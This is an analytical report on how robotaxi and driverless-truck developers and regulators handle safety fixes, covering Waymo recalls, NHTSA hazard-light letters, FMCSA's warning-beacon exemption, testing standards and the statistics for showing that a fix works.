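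A simple formula shows what a narrow exclusion leaves behind. If the fleet would meet N closures in a month, knows about a fraction k of them in time to avoid them, and wrongly enters a fraction f of the rest, the expected number of entries is

N × (1 − k) × f.

Suppose a fleet would meet 10,000 closures a month and wrongly enter one in 1,000 of them, or ten a month. If it avoids 90% of the closures, it wrongly enters one a month. But if its freeway driving then grows tenfold, the number returns to ten, because the cars are no better at recognising the closures they still meet. Better recognition lowers the rate of wrongful entry, f, even for closures nobody knew about.

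Broad exclusions have drawbacks beyond lost business. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) noted that losing freeways could change the routes, length and price of trips. A robotaxi that takes city streets instead also meets more junctions, cyclists and pedestrians, so some of the risk moves to other roads. The size of that effect is unknown, though the overall safety record that Waymo cites suggests its cars handle city streets well. That record is little help in judging whether they are ready to return to freeways.

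Keeping cars away from closures also removes the experience that would show whether a repair has worked. To establish with 95% confidence that its cars enter fewer than one closure in 10,000, Waymo would need them to encounter about 30,000 closures without entering any. That would take three months at 10,000 closures a month, but two and a half years if the cars were kept away from 90% of them. Waymo's tests with specialists behind the wheel can fill part of this gap, because a person can intervene when the software chooses the wrong lane. Simulation can add more cases, but only if the simulated cones and police cars behave like real ones.

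Before California's freeway ban can end, Waymo must satisfy the DMV that its cars can cope. There is no comparable public test for lifting the flood restrictions. More than seven months after the San Antonio incident, those restrictions were still the only remedy Waymo had described for that recall.

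## Hazard lights and warning beacons in place of a manoeuvre

Excluding a situation does not help a vehicle that is already in it. If the vehicle cannot drive to a safe place, or has nobody aboard to do a roadside job, its developer can design it to stop and warn other road users with flashing lights. Those road users then have to notice the vehicle and get round it. Developers have chosen this approach for cars whose drivers stop responding, trucks that break down with nobody aboard, and robotaxis that cannot continue.

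### A driver who stops responding

In March 2016, General Motors wrote to NHTSA about Super Cruise, a freeway driver assistance system it was developing. The driver had to watch the road and take over the steering when prompted. If the driver did not respond, perhaps because of a medical emergency, the car might slow to a stop "in or near the roadway" and hold its brakes until the driver overrode them. It would then switch on its hazard lights.

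A driver in control of the car would normally try to reach the shoulder or an exit. Stopping in the lane avoids an unsupervised lane change and is much safer than driving on with an unconscious driver, but it can leave a stationary car on a freeway.

GM asked whether the automatic hazard lights were legal. The US standard for vehicle lighting, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 108, requires a control for the hazard lights and defines it as a "driver controlled device". A literal reading could rule out a car that switches on the lights by itself.

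NHTSA's earlier letters had not settled the question. On 25 February 2000 the agency accepted automatic hazard lights after a crash. Four days later, it told another correspondent that automatic activation was not "driver controlled" and therefore not allowed. It repeated the general rule in 2005. The letters to GM and Subaru cite these and other decisions:

| Year | What would trigger the lights | Allowed? | Main reason |
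|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Sudden release of the accelerator, anti-lock braking or use of the horn | No | The lights would have a different meaning and could confuse people |
| 2000 and 2002 | A crash | Yes | The meaning is unambiguous |
| 2016 | An unresponsive driver, once the car has stopped (GM) | Yes | Drivers expect hazard lights on a stopped car |
| 2023 | Maximum-force brake assistance (Daimler Trucks) | No | Brake lights already have this purpose |
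| 2025 | An unresponsive driver, while the car is still slowing (Subaru) | Yes | The unresponsive driver is a separate hazard |

In its reply to GM, NHTSA (2016) assumed that the car would also have an ordinary hazard light switch, so it would still have the driver-controlled device. NHTSA also thought the lights were unlikely to confuse other people, because they are meant to show that a vehicle has stopped or is travelling more slowly than the traffic around it, and a stopped car is "the prototypical situation" for using them.

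In February 2020, Subaru asked NHTSA about having the lights come on earlier, while the car was slowing down. It received an answer in July 2025. NHTSA (2025) distinguished this design from that of the Daimler trucks, whose hazard lights came on during hard braking. Subaru's lights would respond to a rare event, the loss of the driver, and would keep their normal flash rate. NHTSA added that it was not approving hazard lights as a general sign that an automated system was active.

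The earlier warning could matter. Neither letter gives a braking rate, but a car slowing from 65 mph at a gentle 2 m/s² would take about 14.5 seconds and roughly 210 metres to stop. During that time, following drivers would see only brake lights with GM's design, but would also see hazard lights with Subaru's.

NHTSA ends both letters by warning that a system that stops a car directly in a roadway might have a safety defect, depending on the circumstances. The lights can therefore comply with the lighting standard even if the stop is unreasonably dangerous. NHTSA also told Subaru that state laws on hazard lights still applied.

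NHTSA reasonably judged that drivers would understand the lights, but it cited no experiments on how drivers react to such a car. Flashing lights do not override the cut-off speed in Ford's cruise control, so some cars may not react to a car showing them.

NHTSA publishes these letters, so the public can read its reasoning. The letters do not include figures on how often such systems stop in a lane.

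### Triangles that nobody can place

When a truck stops on a US highway or its shoulder for anything other than a normal traffic stop, the driver must switch on the hazard lights and, within ten minutes, set out warning devices. These are usually three reflective triangles. In the basic layout, one goes about 10 feet (3 metres) from the truck on the traffic side, one about 100 feet (30 metres) behind it and one about 100 feet ahead. The driver must adjust the layout near a curve or the crest of a hill.

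A driverless truck has nobody to put out warning triangles when it stops. Waymo, which was then also working on trucks, and the driverless truck developer Aurora asked the federal truck regulator, the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), for a five-year exemption so they could use flashing amber beacons high on the cab instead. They wanted other driverless truck operators to have the same permission. FMCSA (2023) published the request that March.

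Beacons can start flashing as soon as the truck stops, and nobody has to walk along a highway to set them up. Their main weakness is their position. If the cab is 60 feet ahead of the back of the trailer, a beacon is about 160 feet (49 metres) further from an approaching driver than the rear triangle. Drivers have to notice the beacon from that much further away to get the same warning time. At 70 mph, a car covers that distance in about 1.6 seconds. On a bend, the trailer or the landscape may hide the beacon.

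### The two beacon tests

Waymo and Aurora each submitted a study from 2022. FMCSA's *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation* (2024) describes both:

| | Waymo's study | Aurora's study |
|---|---|---|
| Who ran it | Virginia Tech Transportation Institute, with Waymo's sponsorship | Aurora |
| Place | Closed test track in Virginia | Interstate 45 in Texas |
| Drivers | 48 participants, half by day and half by night | More than 7,000 passing vehicles, whose drivers did not know about the test |
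| Position of the truck | On the shoulder, in the lane ahead, and on the shoulder after a curve | On the right shoulder, at a straight, two curves and a crest |
| Main result | Participants preferred the beacons | Drivers responded to beacons and triangles in similar proportions |

The companies argued that these results showed the beacons to be at least as safe as triangles. FMCSA disagreed, and the details it gave weaken the claim. On the test track's curve in daylight, 9 of 12 drivers detected the truck with beacons, while all 12 detected it with triangles. When asked which device better signalled a stopped truck, eight of the ten participants who answered chose triangles.

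FMCSA called the result on the curve "significantly" worse, but it could easily be chance. Treat the 24 observations as independent and suppose that the device made no difference. The probability that all three misses would fall in the beacon group is

12/24 × 11/23 × 10/22 ≈ 11%.

The study is also too small to show that the two devices are equally safe. Even 12 detections out of 12 are compatible with a true miss rate above 20%.

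Aurora's study had many more drivers and a more realistic setting. Overall, the response rate was 2.75% higher with beacons than with triangles, but it was slightly lower with beacons in five of the eight combinations of road shape and lighting. Aurora tested each device for only 64 minutes, eight in each combination. It also tested the beacons before the triangles, so changes in traffic between the two periods could have affected the comparison.

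Both studies had a more basic flaw, because neither measured how drivers respond to a stopped truck with no beacons or triangles. Drivers may simply have reacted to the truck itself, which is large. Beacons and triangles would then produce similar results even if neither helped, so the studies could not show whether either warning was useful.

### The refusal of December 2024

FMCSA rejected the request in a notice published on 27 December 2024. By law, it could grant an exemption only if safety would probably be at least as good as under the normal rule. Besides the results above, it had several objections:

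- The companies had asked for permission to use "any configuration of similar effectiveness", which left the position of the beacons too vague to check.
- The tests did not cover the range of curves, weather and trailer heights that trucks would meet across the country.
- A person had switched on the lights in both studies, so they did not show that an automated truck would do so reliably and on time.
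- The companies had not provided evidence of how the beacons would survive an electrical failure.
- The exemption would have covered an unknown number of trucks from unknown operators, without adequate monitoring.

Twenty-five public comments were generally in favour, 25 expressed concerns and one was neutral. The supporters included a national police organisation. FMCSA saw promise in the beacons and invited a narrower request.

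Aurora challenged the refusal in court in January 2025. Land Line's *Aurora says DOT has approved its warning device exemption* quotes Aurora's claim that the decision "stifles innovation". That argument concerned harm to the industry and did not address the flaws in the studies. Aurora dropped the case after FMCSA granted it a temporary waiver in October.

### From a waiver to a five-year exemption

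FMCSA's *Waiver of Warning Device Requirements* (2025) fixed some of the faults in the original request. It required amber beacons at least 100 inches (2.5 metres) above the ground, with backup power and a flash rate different from that of the hazard lights. Trucks had to operate mainly on Interstate highways and could not carry passengers or hazardous materials. Operators had five days to report any crash that happened while the beacons were on or should have been on. The first waiver lasted three months, and FMCSA kept renewing it. The last one, *Waiver of Warning Device Requirements* (2026), ran until 9 October 2026.

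In April 2026 Aurora applied for a five-year exemption. According to FMCSA's *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation* (2026), the company resubmitted the same two studies and added its experience from the first waiver. Over three months, 34 trucks travelled more than 500,000 miles with no beacon faults, and none was involved in a collision while stopped with its beacons on.

The mileage is the wrong measure, because the beacons are on only when a truck has stopped. They were on for nearly ten hours in total, with no crashes. By the rule of thumb for events that have not yet happened, that is compatible with a rate as high as one crash every 3.3 hours. The true rate is surely far lower, but ten hours is too little data to show it.

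FMCSA granted the exemption anyway. It runs from 7 October 2026 to 7 October 2031 and is open to other operators of Level 4 trucks that notify the agency and meet the conditions.

| | Request refused in 2024 | Waiver of October 2025 | Exemption of October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Five years | Three months, renewable | Five years |
| Position of the beacons | Flexible, above the mirrors | At least 100 inches up, at or above the top of the mirrors | Specified points on the cab |
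| Deadline for switching on | The companies promised immediate activation | Ten minutes | Five minutes |
| Backup power | The companies said it was possible | Required | Required |
| Reports | Inadequate monitoring, according to FMCSA | Crashes within five days, and a report for each waiver period | Crashes within five days, and a report each year |

Garner-Bunch (2026), in *FMCSA clears way for driverless trucks to replace warning triangles*, reports that the normal hazard lights must also stay on. Cruz (2026), in *U.S. Approves Beacons Instead of Triangles for Certain Level 4 Autonomous Trucks*, reports that each truck must stay within the operating area validated for it.

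FMCSA also took a more favourable view of the evidence. Infobae's *Estados Unidos autorizó a los camiones sin conductor a prescindir de los triángulos de advertencia* (2026) reports the agency's finding that drivers who saw beacons began to brake or change lanes further from the truck. At night they also braked earlier and passed more slowly. Infobae does not name the studies. Aurora had submitted only the two from 2022, so the agency either used other research or interpreted those results differently.

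The agency also acknowledged that there is no evidence that triangles substantially improve drivers' reaction times. This makes the legal test easier to pass, because a beacon only has to match a device with little demonstrated benefit. That is a fair argument for letting driverless trucks use beacons, but it doesn't show how well either device protects people.

The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association (OOIDA), which represents truckers who own their vehicles, objected that beacons can fail when the truck does. A triangle on the road needs no electricity and still works if the truck is on its side. FMCSA replied that triangles can fall over, and that drivers may place them incorrectly or be too badly hurt to place them. According to Land Line's *FMCSA exemption gives driverless trucks a green light*, the agency had no data suggesting that beacons fail more often.

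That reply is reasonable, but it shifts the burden of proof, because the missing data that counted against the companies in 2024 counted against the critics in 2026. OOIDA's point is strongest for serious crashes, where a fire or rollover could disable both power supplies. A human driver may also be unable to help after such a crash, so having a driver matters most when the truck is wrecked but the driver is unhurt.

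Land Line's *Aurora ramping up its driverless truck production* reports that Aurora expects to have 200 driverless trucks by the end of 2026 and has forecast 30,000 by 2030. If those trucks used their beacons as often as the first 34 did, the beacons would be on for a total of about 35,000 hours a year. Crash reports from that much use would be much better evidence than FMCSA had when it made its decision.

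The exemption also faces opposition in court. On 8 September 2026 Kostas Giannoulias, who hauls freight in a cargo van, challenged the earlier waivers, arguing that they put him at greater risk from stopped driverless trucks. FMCSA called his theory speculative, and on 5 October the court refused to suspend the waiver while it considered the case. That same day he asked the court to reconsider, citing internal documents that he said came from an Aurora employee.

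Unlike most workarounds in cars, this one was open to public comment before the five-year permission began, and Infobae reports that it received 402 comments. However, the waiver let operators mark nonpublic parts of their reports as confidential, so outsiders may not see all the data on how the beacons perform.

### Robotaxis stopped in a traffic lane

A robotaxi that cannot continue may stop in a traffic lane with its hazard lights on. Staying there is sometimes the right choice, as it would have been for Cruise's car after its collision in San Francisco.

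NHTSA's reasoning about GM fits a stopped robotaxi fairly well, since the hazard lights have their usual meaning. But both letters concerned cars with a human driver, and the agency left other automatic uses to be judged case by case. Its warning about stopping in a roadway is at least as relevant to a robotaxi, because nobody in the car can take over and drive it away.

The lights can prevent a collision by helping drivers recognise sooner that the robotaxi is stationary. Suppose a driver approaching at 40 mph realises this from 50 metres away, takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 0.4 g. The driver hits the robotaxi at about 26 mph. If flashing lights help the driver realise this one second sooner, the driver has another 18 metres and just manages to stop. The benefit is smaller in slow traffic, and it disappears if a bend hides the lights or the driver is looking at a phone.

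Hazard lights do not show other drivers whether a robotaxi will move in five seconds or stay for half an hour. They look the same whether the car has broken down or is waiting for someone to cross in front of it. A driver who assumes a breakdown may pull out to pass and come upon a pedestrian hidden by the car. When the car is empty, other drivers also cannot look for a wave or ask what is wrong, as they could with a human driver.

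US hazard lights flash all the turn signals together, and NHTSA notes that automatically turning on the hazard lights can interfere with the turn signals' function. A robotaxi about to pull away has to cancel the hazard lights before it can show which way it is going.

Above all, the lane stays blocked. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a street has two lanes in one direction, each able to carry 800 vehicles an hour, and that 1,000 vehicles an hour want to use it. With one lane blocked, the queue grows by

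1,000 − 800 = 200 vehicles an hour,

or 50 vehicles in 15 minutes. Once the robotaxi has gone, the queue takes another five minutes to clear. Hazard lights may help drivers change lanes earlier and more smoothly, but they do not restore the lost lane. A fire engine in the queue is stuck with everyone else. In the San Francisco power cut, some of Waymo's stopped cars had their hazard lights on, and the streets still jammed.

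The truck studies are the nearest evidence on how drivers respond, but they are a poor match for a robotaxi stopped in city traffic. Aurora's truck was on the shoulder of an Interstate, where drivers could pass without leaving their lane. The Virginia study included a truck stopped in the lane ahead, which is closer to a robotaxi's situation, but it compared beacons with triangles on a test track rather than the same vehicle with and without hazard lights. Neither study can show how much earlier city drivers notice a stopped robotaxi because of its lights, or how safely they then pass it.

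## How such changes are tested and judged

Before releasing a relabelling, a developer should show that the car now behaves correctly in the situation that prompted the change, and that it behaves no worse anywhere else. Developers usually have better evidence for the first, because they have recordings of the incidents they want to prevent. The second is harder to show because one label or priority can affect many situations. For example, Waymo's school bus remedy ranked staying stopped above getting out of the way. That could in principle leave more cars blocking ambulances, and tests with only school buses would not reveal it. There is no evidence that this happened, but Waymo has not published any tests that rule it out.

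### ISO 21448 and UL 4600

The car industry's older safety standard, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions, such as a failed sensor or a computer fault. It does not cover hazards from a system that works as designed but is not good enough, such as Ford's cruise control when it ignores a stopped vehicle at high speed. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers these hazards.

ISO 21448 calls this kind of weakness a "functional insufficiency". The specification may be incomplete, as when Uber's software did not assign pedestrians away from a crosswalk the goal of crossing the road. The system's performance may also be too limited, as when a radar cannot distinguish a stopped car from a roadside sign. A "triggering condition", such as darkness or smoke, turns the weakness into dangerous behaviour.

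ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. The developer has to reduce the risk from known hazards and search for unknown ones. Relabelling a situation addresses a known hazard but can create an unknown one, so the developer needs to repeat the search after the change. The standard does not set an acceptable error rate. Developers choose and justify their own, so they could choose a lenient one.

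UL 4600, first published in 2020 by the US standards organisation UL, covers vehicles that drive without human supervision. It requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Koopman led the drafting, so the standard and his criticisms of Waymo reflect much the same view of safety.

A safety case might claim that the car stays stopped for a loading school bus. This depends on the car recognising the signals, remote agents answering questions about them correctly, and the planner ranking stopping above competing rules. Each of these claims needs its own evidence. The wrong answer from Novi contradicted the claim about remote agents, even though the planner's new ranking may have worked.

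This structure helps developers catch a fix that moves errors elsewhere, because they can trace which claims depend on the part that changed. Waymo's August 2025 software changed how its cars predict the behaviour of other road users, not the rule for school buses. A thorough safety case would have linked the two and prompted a new test. Waymo has not said whether its safety case did so. The method misses any connection that its writers did not think of, and readers can overlook a weak assumption in a well-written argument. UL 4600 also has no numerical pass mark, and US federal law does not require developers to follow either standard.

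### Replay, simulation and regression tests

In a replay test, engineers run new software on sensor data from earlier drives and compare its decisions with those of the old version. Uber did this with the data from Tempe. Replay is inexpensive and uses real lighting, weather and sensor noise. For the school bus fix, it could show whether the new software keeps the car stopped at the point where the old software drove off.

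A recording does not change when new software makes a different decision. If the new software brakes where the recorded car carried on, the camera images still come from a car that is moving forward, and the driver behind does not respond to the braking. Replay is therefore good for finding the first changed decision but poor for showing its consequences. Engineers who replay only the incidents behind a fix will also miss errors that it causes elsewhere, so they need to include ordinary drives, with parked buses, buses pulling out and ambulances waiting behind, and examine every place where the two versions make different decisions.

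In simulation, other road users can respond to the car, and engineers can vary a scene thousands of times. This makes simulation better at finding conflicts between rules, such as when an ambulance approaches from behind while a school bus is loading. It misses anything engineers left out of the model. Some simulations give the planner a perfect list of the objects around the car, which removes the classification errors that a relabelling might cause.

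Waymo filed a recall in November 2026. According to The Straits Times, it followed a collision in which a Waymo car obeyed a police officer's directions at a junction, but something then temporarily hid the officer. A simulation could easily omit that detail, and it would not expose the fault if the simulated officer were always visible.

Regression tests are a fixed set of recorded or simulated situations that every new release must pass. They catch faults in behaviour that used to work. The August 2025 release had this kind of fault, because the priority-vehicle feature had been in the cars earlier without causing it. A test with a loading school bus and another vehicle apparently waiting to get past might have caught the fault. Waymo has not disclosed whether it had such a test.

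These tests cannot catch errors in situations outside the set, and a good total score can hide a bad result within it. The following results are invented:

| Situation | Tests | Failures before the fix | Failures after the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| School bus loading | 1,000 | 30 | 3 |
| Emergency vehicle behind the car | 1,000 | 5 | 25 |
| Total | 2,000 | 35 | 28 |

The total number of failures falls by a fifth, but failures involving emergency vehicles rise fivefold. Setting a separate limit for each situation would stop this release, but only if one of the limits covered emergency vehicles.

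### Staged release and field monitoring

In a staged release, a developer installs new software on part of the fleet before the rest. The software then encounters situations in real traffic that engineers did not plan for, and a bad result affects fewer cars. Comparing updated cars with the others on the same streets can also reveal whether the update has shifted errors from one driving situation to another, if the developer measures more than the behaviour it set out to fix.

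The method works for frequent faults but is weak for rare ones. Waymo told NHTSA that it installed the school bus hotfix in stages over 12 days "following successful validation", but did not describe the validation. If its cars met 5,000 school buses a week and an average of half the fleet had the new software, the updated cars would have met about 4,300 buses in that time. At a violation rate of 1 in 3,000, they would have committed only one or two violations on average even if the fix did nothing, with roughly a one-in-four chance of none.

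Test results also depend on the season, since cars testing a release in July encounter few school buses. Some failures appear only at full scale, such as the queue of requests that stopped Waymo's cars during the San Francisco power cut.

Field monitoring continues after release and can find faults that no one anticipated, as Waymo's did with the school bus problem. The drawback is that someone on the road encounters the fault before monitoring detects it.

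Monitoring can also repeat the car's mistake. On East Oltorf Street, the remote agent told the car that the bus had no active signals. A program that searched the car's records for buses labelled as having active signals could have missed the violation. To catch such cases, reviewers need to check a random sample of encounters without relying on the label, and compare their findings with outside evidence such as video from the buses.

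### How many clean encounters prove a fix

The 3/n rule, which also applied to Tesla's rolling stops, comes from a short calculation. Suppose a car has a probability p of breaking the rule in each encounter, and that encounters are independent. The probability of no violations in n encounters is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a clean run this long would happen only 5% of the time:

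(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which for small p gives p ≈ 3/n.

Waymo claimed that its cars safely handle "thousands of school bus encounters weekly", as Carrier Management (2026) reported. Assume that this means 5,000 a week. Waymo linked 12 citations to the recalled behaviour in the 50 days from 25 September to 14 November 2025. Counting each citation as one violation gives

5,000 × 50/7 ≈ 35,700 encounters, and 12 / 35,700 ≈ 1 in 3,000.

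A tenfold fall would bring the rate to about 1 violation in 30,000 encounters. To show this with 95% confidence, Waymo would need about 89,000 encounters without a violation, which would take 18 weeks.

The figure of 5,000 is a guess, but the 18 weeks do not depend on it. If there were twice as many encounters, the original rate would be half as high, and Waymo would need twice as many clean encounters, which would take the same time to accumulate. The wait is 3 × 10 × 50/12 = 125 days. This holds only if the number of encounters per week stays the same, so school holidays would lengthen the wait and a growing fleet would shorten it.

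If violations occur during the test, it takes longer:

| Violations during the test | Encounters needed to show a tenfold fall | Weeks at 5,000 a week |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89,000 | 18 |
| 1 | 141,000 | 28 |
| 2 | 187,000 | 37 |

The test is hard to pass, so one violation after a fix does not prove that the fix failed. A fix that cut the rate exactly tenfold would still lead to an average of three violations in 89,000 encounters, with only a 5% chance of none. For an 80% chance of no violations, the true rate would have to fall to about one in 400,000 encounters.

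It is much easier to show that a fix has helped at all than to show that it has helped a lot. About 9,000 clean encounters, or less than two weeks' worth, would be enough to show that the rate was below 1 in 3,000. Waymo could still need a whole school semester to show that the improvement was large.

The starting rate is also uncertain. Twelve events in 50 days are compatible with a long-run average of about 6 to 21 per 50 days, so the wait could be between 10 and 35 weeks.

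Waymo told The Straits Times in November 2026 that it had received no citations since March, a period that includes more than 18 weeks of school. That record appears to pass this test, but the 3/n rule requires a starting date chosen before the results are known. A count that starts just after the last citation will always begin with a period without citations. If the count starts in November 2025, when Waymo completed the remedy, the record is not clean, which is why NHTSA opened its recall query. Waymo could fairly restart the count from a later software change, but it did not give a date for the "significant improvements" it mentioned.

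### Why citations undercount violations

A violation leads to a citation only if an officer or a camera records it and the authorities have a way to cite the operator. The first event in Waymo's filing did not lead to a citation. The bus on East Oltorf Street had stop-arm cameras that photograph passing vehicles, but a violation beside a bus without cameras can easily go unrecorded. Atlanta's police write reports instead of citations when they see a driverless car break a traffic law. The 12 citations also cover only the behaviour addressed by the recall.

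A tenfold fall in citations means a tenfold fall in violations only if the share of violations that lead to citations stays constant. If that share drops from one in two to one in four, perhaps because the fleet has expanded into districts with fewer cameras, citations halve even though the cars drive as they did before.

Undercounting also makes the remaining risk look smaller than it is. If one violation in three leads to a citation, the upper bound on the violation rate after n encounters without a citation is about 9/n, not 3/n. Waymo could avoid most of these problems by counting violations in its own recordings and having human reviewers check the labels.

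The counts for human drivers have a similar gap. Austin's school district reported thousands of violations in the school year, and officials attributed the vast majority to human drivers, according to School Bus Fleet. That total leaves out the drivers who stopped correctly, so it cannot be used to calculate a violation rate per encounter.

### Koopman's criticism of quick fixes

Because proving that a fix works takes months, developers often introduce it first and measure the results later. In June 2026, Koopman criticised Waymo's use of this approach in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*. He argued that Waymo kept operating after quick fixes that it said had handled problems with school buses, flooded roads and freeway construction zones, and that more incidents followed in all three cases. He added that the recalls came only after prominent news stories, though he acknowledged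 that this does not prove the stories caused them.

Koopman thought a company that put safety first would have urgently investigated the first construction-zone entry on 11 April, before five more happened on 19 April. He also doubted that any company can track every hazard in real time, which makes temporary restrictions "hard to pull off in practice". He asked what had changed to make the next quick fix more credible, and whether other fixes had failed without news coverage.

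His account fits the construction zones best, because Waymo's April measures did not prevent the May entries. It fits the floods less well, because Waymo decided on the flood recall four days after the San Antonio incident, almost a month before the Atlanta storm showed that its restrictions were too weak.

Waymo's public statements suggest how it might reply. In June it said it had "voluntarily restricted freeway operations" and "proactively notified state and federal regulators", EVwire reported. In November it described two further recalls as "standard steps" in validating and refining its technology, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*.

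The strongest argument for a quick restriction is that it reduces the danger on the day it takes effect. Running the cars unchanged while engineers gather proof would be worse, and the school bus example shows that gathering proof from ordinary driving can take a semester. Waymo also reported no injuries from the faults behind these three recalls.

This is a good defence of making quick fixes, but a weaker defence of relying on them to keep operating. Waymo could have stopped driving in the affected conditions until it had better evidence, as it did on freeways from 19 May. It could also have decided in advance to stop freeway driving automatically at a set limit, such as one more entry into a closed lane.

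Waymo's June remedy for construction zones was a formal recall that followed weeks of software work, yet its cars began entering closed freeway lanes again in October. Haste cannot fully explain that failure. The failure strengthens Koopman's doubts about how Waymo checks its fixes, whether they take one day or two months.

### Emergency scenes and the Zoox recall

In an open letter to developers of driverless cars on 8 July 2026, NHTSA (2026) described a "clear pattern" of interference with police and other emergency workers. Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. Jonathan Morrison, the agency's administrator, called the cars' inability to handle these situations "a functional insufficiency" and said that emergency scenes "are not rare or extreme 'edge cases.'"

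The term "functional insufficiency" comes from ISO 21448, although Morrison did not cite the standard. It means a developer cannot excuse the behaviour by showing that nothing in the car was broken. An edge case is a situation at or beyond the limits of what designers expect, and developers can use the label to justify postponing a fix. Cruise's chief executive reportedly used it for the crash in which one of the company's cars dragged a pedestrian. But an event that is rare for one car can happen regularly across a fleet, as Cruise's own estimate for such crashes showed.

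Morrison did not name any companies or give figures. The Next Web's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* argued that the details pointed to Waymo, and cited a TechCrunch investigation that found at least six incidents in which emergency workers had to take control of Waymo cars. Morrison planned to schedule meetings with developers by the end of July to hear their solutions, but did not specify how well a car must perform. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers* announced that the agency had begun developing national competency standards, which could eventually provide an objective test.

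On the day of the letter, Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, filed a recall of all 105 cars with the affected software. The recall illustrates the problem well, though Morrison did not mention it. Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026) reported both the recall and the letter on 17 July.

According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), an empty Zoox car encountered heavy smoke on 20 June. The smoke hid an active fire scene that had no cones around it. The car entered the scene, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. It then reversed with guidance from a remote employee. Emergency workers later placed cones blocking two of the three lanes. Zoox identified no injuries.

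Zoox described a defect rather than a deliberate choice, saying its software might not detect and respond to heavy smoke. The company left the cause field blank. Its Safety Committee decided on the recall on 7 July, the day before Morrison's letter, although Zoox had been discussing the event with NHTSA since late June.

In the first version of its report, Zoox told NHTSA that it had strengthened its existing measures to keep cars away from active fires and would release new software later. These measures are a workaround, since they move fire scenes outside the conditions in which the cars drive. They can work only if Zoox learns about a fire before a car reaches it. Zoox released the software on 15 July and said it improved the cars' existing ability to detect and respond to heavy smoke. This addresses the problem more directly, but Zoox published no test results.

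Ordinary driving could hardly prove that the software works. Zoox found only one event of this kind. The affected software had been in use for 58 days when it happened, so by the same calculation as for the school buses, showing a tenfold fall would take

3 × 10 × 58 = 1,740 days,

or nearly five years with a fleet of the same size. Zoox would have to rely on staged smoke, recordings and simulation instead. Those tests should include harmless steam and exhaust fumes, because a car that brakes for every cloud of vapour has exchanged one error for another.

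Zoox's search for similar events may also have missed earlier encounters with heavy smoke. If the software did not recognise the smoke, the cars' own labels would be a poor way to find those encounters, and Zoox did not explain how it searched.

### Fewer injuries or fewer violations

Even with complete data, people can disagree about whether a change is good enough. Some may judge it by whether the cars injure fewer people overall than human drivers do, and others by whether the cars obey each rule that protects people in a particular situation.

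Waymo has strong evidence that its cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers. It reports 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries in the cities where it operates, according to NPR. A peer-reviewed comparison by Waymo's researchers, published in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025, covered 56.7 million driverless miles and found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. The researchers work for the company, but they published their methods, and small errors in the comparison would not easily explain such large reductions.

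The argument for this standard is that injuries matter more than technical violations. Taking robotaxis off the road because they sometimes break a rule, as was proposed during school runs in Austin, could cause more injuries than it prevents.

An overall injury record is almost useless for judging one relabelling. The 12 citations in Waymo's filing involved no collisions, so they did not affect its injury record. Even if one violation in 100 injured a child, 12 violations would cause 0.12 injuries on average, too few to notice. The record also covers several versions of the software, so much of it may predate the latest change.

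California's freeway ban is the clearest recent example of the other standard. The DMV did not wait for a car to hit a road worker before imposing it. Waymo told CBS News that the incidents on US Route 101 had involved no injuries or collisions.

The best argument for this approach is that people put themselves in danger because they expect drivers to follow the rule. A child walks in front of a school bus because traffic is supposed to stop, and a road worker steps into a lane because it is closed. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, made a similar point about the car that tried to pass a police traffic break. He thought Waymo's cars avoided collisions well enough that the outcome probably would not have been too bad, but he worried about a robotaxi on a road that workers or police believed was effectively closed.

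An average can also hide a defect that affects a small group, even when the average is accurate. In a letter about Tesla's driver assistance, the Office of Senator Markey criticized the company's methods and warned that misleading safety statistics can "obscure whether the technology is creating safety defects".

Requiring strict compliance with every rule would be a poor standard too. A car may have to cross a double yellow line to get round a broken-down lorry, and police sometimes direct drivers through a red light. Counting violations gives a slow pass beside an empty bus the same weight as a fast one beside a crossing child. It can also hold robotaxis to a higher standard than human drivers, five of whom passed the bus on East Oltorf Street.

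The injury record is the better basis for deciding whether a robotaxi service should operate. For judging a particular change, the rate of violations per encounter, weighted by the danger of each violation, is more useful because it can reveal a fault before anyone is hurt. A developer should compare that rate with the rate for careful human drivers in the same situation. In its school bus filing, Waymo left out the figures on human drivers that its Safety Board had reviewed.

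## What developers must disclose

Developers do not have to publish how many school buses or closed lanes their cars encounter, so outsiders can rarely calculate how often a robotaxi breaks a rule in those encounters. NHTSA does not approve driving software before a company puts it on the road, so most US disclosure starts after something has gone wrong. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that the agency evaluates automated vehicles through investigations and recalls, under standards designed mainly for cars with human drivers.

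| Channel | What triggers it | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Part 573 report | The manufacturer or NHTSA determines that there is a safety defect | The defect, the events behind the decision and the remedy |
| Standing General Order | A crash of a listed kind, with the automation on in the previous 30 seconds | The circumstances of the crash, minus redactions |
| Information request | An NHTSA investigation | Whatever NHTSA asks for, minus redactions |
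| California's rules | A permit application, a crash, certain failures or a police notice | The broad limits of the permit, and events in California |

### The recall report

A manufacturer must file a Part 573 report within five working days of determining that a defect is related to safety. NHTSA's *Defect and Noncompliance Responsibility and Reports* (2020) lists the main contents:

- the affected vehicles, their number and the estimated percentage with the defect
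- a summary and a detailed description of the defect, with the safety risk
- a chronology of the main events behind the decision
- the remedy and the dates for notifying owners

The list of required disclosures has no separate item for the cause of a defect. The NHTSA form that manufacturers must use has a box for the cause, so leaving it blank looks like an omission. But a manufacturer can argue that a detailed description of the defect already covers everything on the list.

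A manufacturer must also amend its report within five working days of learning something new about the affected vehicles, the remedy or the notification dates. This duty does not cover the description of the defect or the chronology, so the provision sets no deadline for reporting a root cause that engineers find a month after the filing.

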